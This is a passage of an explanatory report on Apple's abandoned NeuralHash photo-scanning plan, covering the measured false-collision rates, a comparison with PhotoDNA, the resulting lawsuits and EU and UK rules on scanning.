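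Applied to Apple's first proposal, the method showed that the protocol did not check whether the hashes it received from Apple's software were the ones NCMEC had sent to Apple. Apple later promised to publish a code for each list, which would have let users check whether two lists matched, but not whether either matched what NCMEC had supplied. The method also showed that a phone could be made to submit the hash of one picture and upload another.

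Canetti and colleagues also found a leak they had not seen in any earlier academic or policy discussion. Apple stored photos with *convergent encryption*, which derives each file's key from the file itself. Identical files then look identical when encrypted, so Apple needs to keep only one copy. If Alice and Bob both store the same listed picture, and only Bob has enough matches to pass the threshold, Apple can decrypt Bob's copy, see that Alice's account holds the same encrypted file, and learn what Alice has. Apple had promised to learn nothing about matching pictures in accounts below the threshold.

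The leak works only for exact copies, since changing one pixel changes the encrypted file. It would also matter more on a service with end-to-end encryption. Canetti and colleagues believed iCloud Photos was such a service, but in 2021 Apple could already read the photos stored there, so the leak broke Apple's promise but gave it no new access. Canetti and colleagues also thought that US law might oblige Apple to report Alice as well as Bob, in which case the threshold of 30 would not have protected her.

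The method treats the perceptual hash as a black box with no guaranteed properties, because nobody has proved any for hashes like Apple's. It therefore does not show how often the hash would match the wrong picture or miss the right one, which was the part of Apple's plan under most attack. Apple's cryptographers could have used the method to find the leak, but they would still have needed someone to test the network.

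## Collisions between unaltered photographs, 2021 to 2026

Most iPhone owners would never have been targeted by an attacker, so their risk depended on how often two unaltered photographs happen to share a hash. Apple had found three false matches in 100 million photos, and outsiders could now measure the rate themselves with Ygvar's copy of the network.

### Two pairs in ImageNet

On 19 August 2021, the day after Cornelius posted his grey square, Brad Dwyer reported a search for natural collisions in Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021). He had hashed 1,431,168 ImageNet pictures and looked for any two with the same 96 bits. He found 8,272 exact duplicates and 595 matches between files that were not identical. He looked through the 595 and found that nearly all were correct, because each matched versions of the same picture that had been resized, stretched, cropped or watermarked.

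Two of the matches were false. A photograph of a nail had the same hash as one of a snow ski, and a photograph of a hatchet had the same hash as one of a nematode, a kind of worm. Both pairs had solid-coloured backgrounds. With an ideal 96-bit hash, a collision would be unlikely until the collection was about 200 million times larger.

Dwyer estimated the collision rate at 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but he squared the number of pictures, which counts each pair twice. There are about 1.02 trillion pairs, so the rate is about 2 in a trillion. Two collisions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate for pictures like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7 in a trillion.

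Dwyer guessed that abuse images would collide less often than ImageNet pictures, because abuse images were probably more like the pictures Apple had used to train the network. Apple had said that it did not train on abuse images, and later tests on photographs of people were evidence against Dwyer's guess.

He also started a public catalogue of natural collisions, Roboflow's *neuralhash-collisions* (2021), which he last updated in December 2022. He asked contributors to prove that their pictures predated the leak, since anyone could now force a collision and call it natural. Sarah Jamie Lewis of Open Privacy had found image pairs whose hashes differed by only two or three bits, which Apple's exact-match protocol would not have counted as matches.

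McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, used more varied photographs, comparing about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr images. On average, two NeuralHashes differed in 49.7% of their bits, close to the ideal 50%. But the closest pair differed in only five bits, whereas the closest of 50 million pairs of random hashes would differ in about 21. They had removed identical files but not near-duplicates, so that pair may have been two versions of one photo. Fifty million pairs are also far too few to measure an error rate of two in a trillion.

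### Photographs of faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested whether the subject of a photograph matters. They ran NeuralHash on the 202,599 celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection that they also used for PhotoDNA, and on the same number of pictures without people from the PASS collection. They chose faces because they are common in abuse images and on phones. They also made four blurred versions of the portraits. Three blurred the whole picture to different degrees, and one blurred only the face, as abusers may do to hide their identity.

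Before looking for collisions, they checked whether each bit was 1 about half the time. If a bit is 1 in a share *p* of photos, two photos agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two photos have a 50% chance of matching on a bit that is equally often 0 and 1, and a 68% chance on a bit that is 1 in 80% of photos. If the bits are independent, multiplying these chances for all 96 bits gives the chance that two hashes are equal. The researchers used that figure to estimate how many photos it should take to find a first collision.

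| Photos | Bits that are 1 in under 35% or over 65% of photos | Photos expected before the first collision | Photos hashed before the first false collision | False collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without people | 0 | 2^47.8 | none found | 0 |
| Faces, unblurred | 30 | 2^43.5 | 2^16.1 | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 39 | 2^41.1 | 2^15.2 | 12 |
| Only the face blurred | 49 | 2^38.9 | 2^16.1 | 6 |
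| Faces, medium blur | 51 | 2^37.5 | 2^12.6 | 126 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 61 | 2^34.1 | 2^11.6 | 270 |

The first false collision between unblurred faces came after about 70,000 photos. If uneven bits were the only weakness, it would have been expected after 12 trillion. Unevenness reduces the hash's 96 bits to the equivalent of about 86, but the observed collisions imply about 31, so most of the loss must come from bits that change together. Ten bits that always flip at the same time distinguish two portraits no better than one bit does.

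The researchers also tested for dependence by counting how often each pair of bits agreed. For unblurred faces, 14% of the pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for photos without people. This test also picks up bits that are unevenly split between 0 and 1, because two independent bits that each equal 1 in 80% of photos would agree 68% of the time. The early collisions are better evidence of dependence.

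The photos without people produced no false collisions, which fits Dwyer's result. At his rate, a set of that size would produce about 0.04.

Blurring the whole picture removes the details that distinguish one portrait from another, so collisions unsurprisingly became common. In the heavily blurred set, two of the hashes each belonged to five different photos. The researchers blurred photos because abusers hide faces, but the set closest to that practice, in which only the face was blurred, had the fewest false collisions of any face set. The figure of 270 comes from a stress test and is weak evidence about ordinary photos.

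Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say they were the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer had published two pairs in 2021. Their reference list does not include him. In the abstract on the conference's website, they omit the word "natural" and claim the first exact collisions, although it mentions the forced collisions from 2021. Their new contributions are the collisions between faces, the larger count and the analysis of the bits.

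They repeated the search with the newer version of NeuralHash from Macs. Their table shows that it also made 12 false collisions on unblurred faces, though their text describes a decrease. With only the face blurred, the number rose from 6 to 90. Any changes Apple made at the end of 2023 did not make the hash better at telling faces apart.

According to the researchers, Apple told them that it had reproduced their results "without exception", acknowledged the problems and was investigating solutions. This strongly supports the counts, but it doesn't establish how often the hash would fail on abuse images, which the researchers had not tested.

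### Copies that did not match

With exact matching, NeuralHash missed 64.7% of the near-duplicates among the same portraits when they were unblurred and 77.3% when only the face was blurred. The researchers' own counts for the unblurred set, 1,559 matches out of 4,629, give a miss rate of 66.3%. They believed that Apple would also have accepted near-matches, but Apple's published protocol could not detect them, so the exact-match figures are the relevant ones for the 2021 plan.

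These figures overstate how many copies Apple would have missed, though. The researchers counted two pictures as near-duplicates if they were identical, had different filters, or showed the same person in a very close pose. Pictures of the last kind may be separate photographs taken a moment apart, which a system for finding copies of a known file does not need to match. The paper does not give separate miss rates for the three kinds, so the rate for true copies is unknown. Struppek and colleagues found that rotating an image by one degree flips about five bits of its hash, which suggests the rate could still be high.

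### The same test on PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA accepts near-matches, so its results depend on the distance threshold. Earlier researchers had recommended a threshold between 150 and 175 and reported no false matches below a distance of 200. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one at 144, between two unblurred portraits. Above a distance of 225, false matches became so common that the two researchers stopped counting them.

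The researchers stress that at 175 PhotoDNA made more false matches than NeuralHash. At 150, however, it did better than NeuralHash on both counts:

| Unblurred faces | False matches | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, exact matching | 12 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

On these portraits, the older PhotoDNA with a stricter threshold was clearly better. Its longer hash and tolerance for small changes probably both helped. The researchers also tried the other common distance measure, with the threshold of 1,800 that Prokos and colleagues had used, and PhotoDNA did worse.

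The estimate of one in 20 billion pairs is based on a single false match, so the true rate could be 40 times lower or more than five times higher.

### Estimates for 100 million photographs

To estimate what would happen with more photos, the researchers asked how short a perfectly random hash would have to be to collide as often as NeuralHash or PhotoDNA had. For unblurred faces under NeuralHash, the answer was 30.7 bits. In the first version of the study, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) had put it at 32 bits and concluded that false positives would make a large deployment "unworkable". They then used the birthday calculation to work out what share of a larger collection would collide:

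| | Equivalent random hash | 1 million photos | 10 million photos | 100 million photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 30.7 bits | 0.06% | 0.55% | 5.46% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 26.0 bits | 1.48% | 13.84% | 77.51% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 34.2 bits | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.51% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 29.2 bits | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

The researchers call these percentages false positive rates, but each is the share of photos in a collection that have the same hash as at least one different photo in that collection. The share grows with the collection because each photo has more others to collide with. It is not the chance that a scanning service would wrongly flag a photo. A service compares each photo with a list, so that chance depends on the length of the list and stays the same however many photos people upload.

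Similarly, about 70,000 portraits were enough to find some colliding pair, but matching one particular portrait's hash would take about 1.7 billion.

The researchers' predictions closely matched the collisions they had counted, including when they used only 56 of the 96 bits to make collisions common enough to compare. This confirms that collisions increase in proportion to the number of pairs, as they must in any random sample of one kind of photo. The match cannot show that 100 million photos from users' phones would behave like 202,599 portraits of celebrities.

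In their conclusion, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compare these shares with the rate of one in 50 billion claimed for PhotoDNA, and write that they observed rates from one in a thousand to more than one in ten. But the highest share they observed was 0.29%, for heavily blurred faces under NeuralHash. The higher rates are extrapolated.

Their broader conclusion holds under a fairer comparison. At a threshold of 150, a list of only 1,000 portraits would wrongly match about one new portrait in 20 million. If the 2008 requirement of one error in 50 billion applies per picture, as it was worded, PhotoDNA's error rate on photos like these is more than 2,000 times too high, even with such a short list.

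The researchers cite real-world support from Meta, which reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, and consider this in line with their PhotoDNA estimates. But a rate "after appeals" is probably the share of *flagged* items that were wrongly flagged, which is a different quantity from those estimates. If a service flagged 1 million of 10 billion uploads and 0.12% of the flags were wrong, it would have wrongly flagged 1,200 uploads, or about one in 8 million.

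### Reconciling the figures with Apple's test

The results look contradictory until one asks what each of them counted:

| Test | What it compared | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2021 | 100 million photos with a list of undisclosed length | 3 | 30 per billion photos |
| Dwyer, 2021 | ImageNet pictures with each other | 2 | 2 per trillion pairs |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | Celebrity portraits with each other | 12 | about 585 per trillion pairs |

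Multiplying a rate per pair by the length of the list gives a rate per photo. With a list of one million hashes, Dwyer's rate becomes about 2 false matches per million photos, which is twice Apple's worst-case assumption and 65 times the rate Apple measured. Dwyer thought the two results were "probably in the right ballpark" if the list had fewer than a million entries. That is generous for a list of nearly a million, since Dwyer's rate would match Apple's measured rate with a list of about 15,000.

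The rate for portraits would agree with Apple's only if the list had about 50 entries, and it was surely longer than that. Apple's test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures, which found no false matches, supports a similar conclusion. If those pictures had collided with the list as often as the portraits collided with each other, even a list of 10,000 hashes should have produced about three false matches.

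The portraits were much more alike than the pictures in Apple's tests. Most show one face from the front, with little background. Most phone photographs don't look like that, and presumably neither do most images on the list.

Both results can still be right. Suppose that the list had 500,000 hashes, and that 1 percent of its images and 1 percent of Apple's test photos resembled the CelebA portraits. The 1 million portraits among the test photos would then form 5 billion pairs with the 5,000 portraits on the list. The rate for portraits would produce 2.9 false matches among those pairs, and Apple found three. These shares are invented for illustration, but they show that Apple's low average could include a much higher rate for one kind of photo.

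That matters because Apple's promise applied to accounts, and accounts differ. A photographer who takes portraits for a living would have a library of exactly the kind of picture on which NeuralHash did worst. The risk to that person depends on how long the list is and how many of its images look like portraits:

| Hashes on the list | Share resembling the portraits | False matches per million portraits uploaded | Largest library of portraits that meets Apple's one-in-a-trillion target |
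|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1% | 3 | about 2 million |
| 12.1 million | 1% | 71 | about 80,000 |
| 12.1 million | 100% | 7,100 | about 800 |

The calculation uses Apple's threshold of 30 and assumes, as Apple did, that errors are independent. In the first row, the threshold protects even an enormous library. In the last, a wedding photographer could exceed the target with one afternoon's photographs, although nothing suggests that a real list is like that. The middle row is closer to what could have happened as the list grew, and few people other than professionals have 80,000 portraits. For most accounts, natural collisions would probably not have reached Apple's threshold, even at the rates the KU Leuven researchers measured.

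A service that acts on a single match would lack the protection of a threshold. At the rates in the middle row, a person who shared 1,000 portraits would have about a 7% chance of at least one false match.

### Which measurement would predict errors in use

Apple's way of testing was right in principle, because it compared photographs with hashes from real abuse images and so gave an error rate per photo. But nobody outside Apple can interpret that rate. In Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, written within about a week of Apple's paper, Sarah Jamie Lewis objected that the error rate depends directly on the length of the hash list, which Apple had not disclosed, and that Apple had said almost nothing about the 100 million photos it tested. She also warned that a hash designed for all images might not behave the same way on all of them, which later results on faces confirmed.

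She thought 100 million photos was a small sample as well. WhatsApp users alone sent about 4.5 billion a day in 2017. That volume would produce 135 false matches a day at Apple's measured rate and 4,500 at its worst-case rate.

Anyone can adjust a rate per pair for a longer list, but a rate measured on one kind of picture cannot be applied to another, as the 300-fold gap between ImageNet and the portraits shows. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that CelebA is a narrow collection. More than 70% of its pictures show white people, so nobody knows whether NeuralHash confuses some groups of people more often than others. If it does, innocent users in those groups would face a higher risk of a false match.

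Apple could have dealt with some of this over time. It said it might change the threshold after measuring the error rate further, and promised never to set it below what the one-in-a-trillion target required. But a false-match rate measured on one list no longer holds once the list grows. If the list doubled, the rate would roughly double, and Apple would have had to repeat the test.

The most useful experiment would compare hash lists made from real abuse images with photographs grouped by account, and report the number of false matches for the worst accounts as well as the average. Only organisations that hold such images could make these lists. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked several parties with access to such images to help test the hashes on them, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper.

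## Apple's withdrawal, the lawsuits and the laws on scanning, 2021 to 2026

Apple postponed its scanning plan on 3 September 2021, 16 days after Cornelius posted his grey square. It cited feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, and promised to spend the coming months gathering more and improving the system. Apple never released an improved version. In December 2022 it cancelled the plan to scan iCloud Photos and introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud photos and backups. Apple has no key to the photos of people who switch it on, so only software on the phone could check them, as the cancelled plan had proposed.

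In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the cancellation in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that wanted Apple to scan. He wrote that searching everyone's stored data would "create new threat vectors for data thieves to find and exploit". He also feared that searching for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance and searches of encrypted messages. Two years earlier he had defended the plan to TechCrunch, saying Apple now had technology that could "balance strong child safety and user privacy". Both statements appear in *Attorney General v. Apple, Inc* (2026), the West Virginia Attorney General's lawsuit complaint over the cancellation.

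### How far the collisions caused the withdrawal

Opposition was already strong before anyone outside Apple could run NeuralHash. By mid-August Apple employees had posted more than 800 complaints about the plan on an internal Slack channel, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Apple had also begun to make concessions, promising to use only hashes supplied by organisations in more than one country, publishing the threshold of 30, and saying it would refuse government requests to add other images. These concessions covered who controlled the list and when Apple would look at photos, but not whether somebody could forge a match.

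The collisions probably added to the pressure on Apple. They disproved its claim that only nearly identical pictures could share a hash, and they gave reporters a pair of pictures that anyone could understand. Apple's promise to improve the system before releasing it is also consistent with a plan to repair the hash.

The collisions explain the cancellation less well. Apple had 15 months to retrain the network or strengthen the second hash, and it had told reporters in August 2021 that its design already accounted for collisions. A better hash would not have addressed the concern that governments would demand a wider search. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* attributes the 2021 delay to such warnings from researchers and privacy groups.

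Neuenschwander mentioned errors in his letter, but his example came from other platforms, where scanning had wrongly implicated parents over ordinary pictures of their babies. That is a different problem from two unrelated pictures sharing a hash. His account isn't conclusive, since a company would rather say it was defending its customers' privacy than admit that its software was weak. The legal scholar Goldman, in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, suggests that Apple abandoned the plan because NeuralHash "apparently wasn't as good" as PhotoDNA, but he offers no evidence that this was Apple's motive.

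### Whether scanning would have spread

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "utterly inevitable" that governments would demand other uses of the system once it existed, and that other phone makers would come under pressure to copy it. WhatsApp made a similar objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described the plan as a back door to surveillance and censorship and organised a petition against it.

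*Bugs in our Pockets*, published by Abelson and his co-authors in October 2021, gave the fullest technical version of this argument. It appeared after the postponement but more than a year before the cancellation. A matching program works the same way whatever its list contains, so the mathematics does not limit it to abuse images. A program running on the phone could also reach files that the owner never uploads, whereas a server that scans uploads can see only what people send to it. Apple planned to check only photos bound for iCloud, but a software update could have removed that limit.

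Apple answered with technical safeguards and a promise to refuse demands to search for other material. The two-country rule and the single list for all users would have made it difficult for one government to add to the list secretly. These safeguards would have done little against a law that openly required Apple to search for something else. Apple could then have kept its promise only by breaking the law or leaving the country.

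Facebook had already used matching against copies of the Christchurch video in 2019, a use many people would approve of. This shows that a company can extend matching to other material without inventing anything, but not that a democratic government would turn it against political speech.

West Virginia's lawyers call the privacy objections "alarmist and unfounded" in their complaint. They point out that Apple itself said the system could detect only abuse images on the list, and they argue that Neuenschwander's later warning misled the public. Apple's two positions are hard to reconcile. The 2021 assurances described how Apple intended to run the system, while the 2023 letter dealt with what others might force Apple to do. If the letter was right, the earlier assurances were less firm than Apple made them sound.

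The lawyers also cite Enhanced Visual Search, which Apple introduced in 2024. It identifies landmarks and other objects in people's photos by matching them against an index on Apple's servers, using encryption to hide the photos from Apple. The lawyers' comparison is fair in that Apple was willing to build photo matching into its phones for another purpose. But the feature gives its results to the photos' owner, whereas the 2021 system would have given them to Apple.

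### The case for scanning

Child protection organisations had welcomed the plan. John Clark, NCMEC's president, called it "a game changer" and said that privacy and child protection could coexist. On the day of the announcement another NCMEC executive, Marita Rodriguez, wrote to Apple's privacy team that thousands of exploited children would be rescued because of the team's work. She also dismissed the expected critics as "the screeching voices of the minority".

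The argument for matching is that each copy in circulation lets another stranger see a record of a child's abuse, and that matching is the only practical way to find known copies among billions of photos. Google, Meta and Microsoft already used matching. In 2023 Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports, compared with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta.

These numbers depend on how many people share files through a service and on whether the company looks for abuse material, so they do not measure how much of it each company holds. People constantly share pictures on Meta's social networks, while much of what iCloud stores never leaves the owner's account. But the type of service alone cannot explain a difference of more than 5,000 times between Apple and Google, and Apple's decision not to scan is the obvious reason for much of it.

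West Virginia's complaint describes two criminal cases that show how company reports can help investigators. In one, Facebook reported a video that a man had sent on Messenger, and the investigation ended in a guilty plea. In the other, charity workers happened to find a convicted sex offender with an iPhone he was not allowed to have, and he told his probation officer that it contained abuse material. Apple's system would have given investigators a chance to catch him without relying on luck, but it might have missed him, because he would have needed iCloud Photos switched on and about 30 listed pictures.

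The complaint also wrongly attributes to NCMEC the criticism that Apple's record on child protection is "rotten" and that the cancellation is one of the greatest tragedies for survivors. The footnote cites the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a separate campaign group.

### Amy v. Apple

Two survivors, named in court papers as Amy and Jessica, sued Apple in the federal court for northern California. They said that images of their childhood abuse still circulated on iCloud, and they wanted to represent other victims too. Their main legal theory was *design defect*, under which a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by an unsafe product if a safer design was available. They argued that Apple could safely have added detection of known images, as its competitors had done with PhotoDNA and as Apple had planned to do with NeuralHash.

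Apple relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post or store. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026. She reasoned that the survivors' injuries came from material other people had shared, and that the duty they wanted to impose on Apple, to find and stop that material, is a publisher's duty. Apple could meet that duty only by reviewing users' content, since "a tool that detects CSAM must review CSAM to make such a determination". Apple's knowledge that people were probably misusing iCloud did not change her conclusion.

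The survivors tried to fit their case into three exceptions that earlier courts had recognised, all of which Goldman discusses:

| Earlier case | When Section 230 does not protect a company | Why the exception did not apply to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Doe v. Twitter | Its system for reporting abuse is faulty, and it can repair the system without monitoring content | The survivors complained about missing detection, not about a reporting system |
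| Lemmon v. Snap | Its own feature, such as a photo filter, causes the harm | Apple had not created any of the content |
| Roommates.com | It helps to shape the unlawful content | Apple had not changed the images |

In the judge's reading, choosing between NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and no detection at all is a decision about moderating content, so Section 230 covers it however well the hash works. She therefore did not have to decide whether NeuralHash worked, and evidence about collisions could not help or hurt Apple.

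She was plainly unhappy with the result. She wrote that US law allows companies to scan but doesn't require them to, and that if lawmakers want Apple to act, "they must require it under the law". She acknowledged that millions of people would lose some privacy as a result, but called the children in the images "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape".

Goldman thought she had passed over the drawbacks too quickly, mentioning encryption only twice. He argued that forcing Apple to scan private files would create a danger that governments could exploit. His objection is strongest for people who have turned on Advanced Data Protection, because only a scanner on their own device could check their photos. For everyone else, Apple holds the keys and could match photos on its servers, as other companies do. That would keep the hash function off the phone, but a government could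 still ask for a wider list.

The dismissal was with prejudice, so the survivors cannot file the same claims again and can only appeal. Goldman expected the case to go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but would not predict the outcome.

### West Virginia's suit

On 19 February 2026 West Virginia's attorney general, John B. McCuskey, sued Apple in a state court. His office's *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple* describes the case as the first of its kind by a government body. The state alleges defective design, negligence, public nuisance and breaches of its consumer protection law. One of the consumer claims concerns Apple's privacy policy, which lists scanning uploads for child sexual exploitation material among the ways Apple may use personal data. The state says Apple does no such scanning and so misleads its customers.

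Much of the publicity concerned a text in which Eric Friedman, who ran Apple's anti-fraud work, told a colleague that Apple was the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". The state presents this as Apple's description of itself. The text is evidence that a senior employee saw a serious problem, but it is not the result of a company investigation.

Unlike the California case, the West Virginia complaint challenges the quality of the hash, alleging that Apple failed to make NeuralHash as accurate as PhotoDNA. It gives false-positive rates of about 1 in 100,000 for NeuralHash and 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. The state makes the claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but has not yet proved it.

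The state's figure for NeuralHash is about 300 times the rate Apple measured and ten times the worst case Apple assumed. Its figure for PhotoDNA is the unconfirmed one that Farid gave Congress. The state may still be right that PhotoDNA is better at telling pictures apart. On Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's unblurred portraits, NeuralHash made 12 times as many false matches as PhotoDNA at its stricter setting, but the state's figures imply 500,000 times as many.

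The state's lawyers also write in the complaint that hash values are "distinctive and without duplicates", and that every abuse image therefore has its own. If that were true of NeuralHash, it could not have the flaw they allege.

The state has a better argument that the threshold of 30 was too cautious. Apple set it to protect a library larger than any on iCloud. At Apple's worst-case error rate, a threshold of eight would have met the one-in-a-trillion target for a library of 100,000 photos. But a very low threshold would be dangerous at the state's own error rate of one innocent photo in 100,000. If Apple acted on a single match, it would wrongly flag about one in ten people with 10,000 photos. A threshold of eight would also help a forger, who would need to plant eight pictures instead of 30.

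The state is seeking damages and a court order requiring effective detection. It suggests PhotoDNA as one alternative, which could run on Apple's servers or its devices. If Apple put PhotoDNA on phones, it would face the same problem it had with NeuralHash, because outsiders now know PhotoDNA's formula and can create exact collisions.

The two sides have so far argued mostly about which court should hear the case. Apple moved it to federal court on 1 April. According to Legal Newsline's *Apple wants W.Va. child sex abuse case in federal court*, Apple also argued that a state cannot make a company search its users' content, because this would conflict with federal law and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. Courts can generally use evidence from a company's voluntary searches, but if the law requires the company to search, a judge may treat it as the government's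 agent and exclude evidence it found without a warrant. Congress would face the same problem if it followed Judge Wise's advice.

To justify moving the case to federal court, Apple argued that it was acting under a federal officer when it made reports to NCMEC. Douglas (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, that the federal court had rejected this argument and returned the case to state court in West Virginia. Apple has given notice that it will appeal, according to *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* (West Virginia Attorney General's Office). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims about NeuralHash.

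### Rules in the European Union

EU privacy law restricts the scanning of private messages. A temporary 2021 regulation exempted companies that voluntarily look for child sexual abuse, and in 2024 lawmakers extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. Voluntary scanning after that date needed another extension or a permanent law. The exemption covers messaging, so it would not have settled whether Apple could scan a private photo library.

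In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law under which authorities could order messaging and storage services, including encrypted ones, to detect abuse material. The European Parliament wanted to limit such orders to suspects and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped compulsory detection and chose to make the voluntary exception permanent. By the end of 2025 neither body supported general compulsory scanning, but they still had to agree on a common text.

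The temporary rule and the Commission's proposal both require companies to use technology that keeps errors as low as possible, but neither sets a test for deliberately altered pictures. The one-in-50-billion rate that the Commission cited for PhotoDNA in 2023 does not cover forged matches either.

### Rules in the United Kingdom

Britain has gone further, at least in law. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. To be accredited, the technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy approved by the government. While Parliament was finishing the Act, ministers said Ofcom would use this power only where suitable technology existed. In December 2024 Ofcom began consulting on what the standards should be.

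Ofcom's codes of practice, in force since March 2025, already recommend perceptual hash matching for some services, including file-sharing services at high risk of hosting abuse images. The recommendation applies to content that users share publicly, so it does not cover private photo libraries. Ofcom expects people to review a proportion of the matches.

Ofcom discussed deliberate attacks in its 2022 overview of perceptual hashing. Whether an accuracy standard accounts for them depends on which pictures the testers choose. NeuralHash might have met a demanding standard on Apple's ordinary photographs, but not on pictures altered to force a match.
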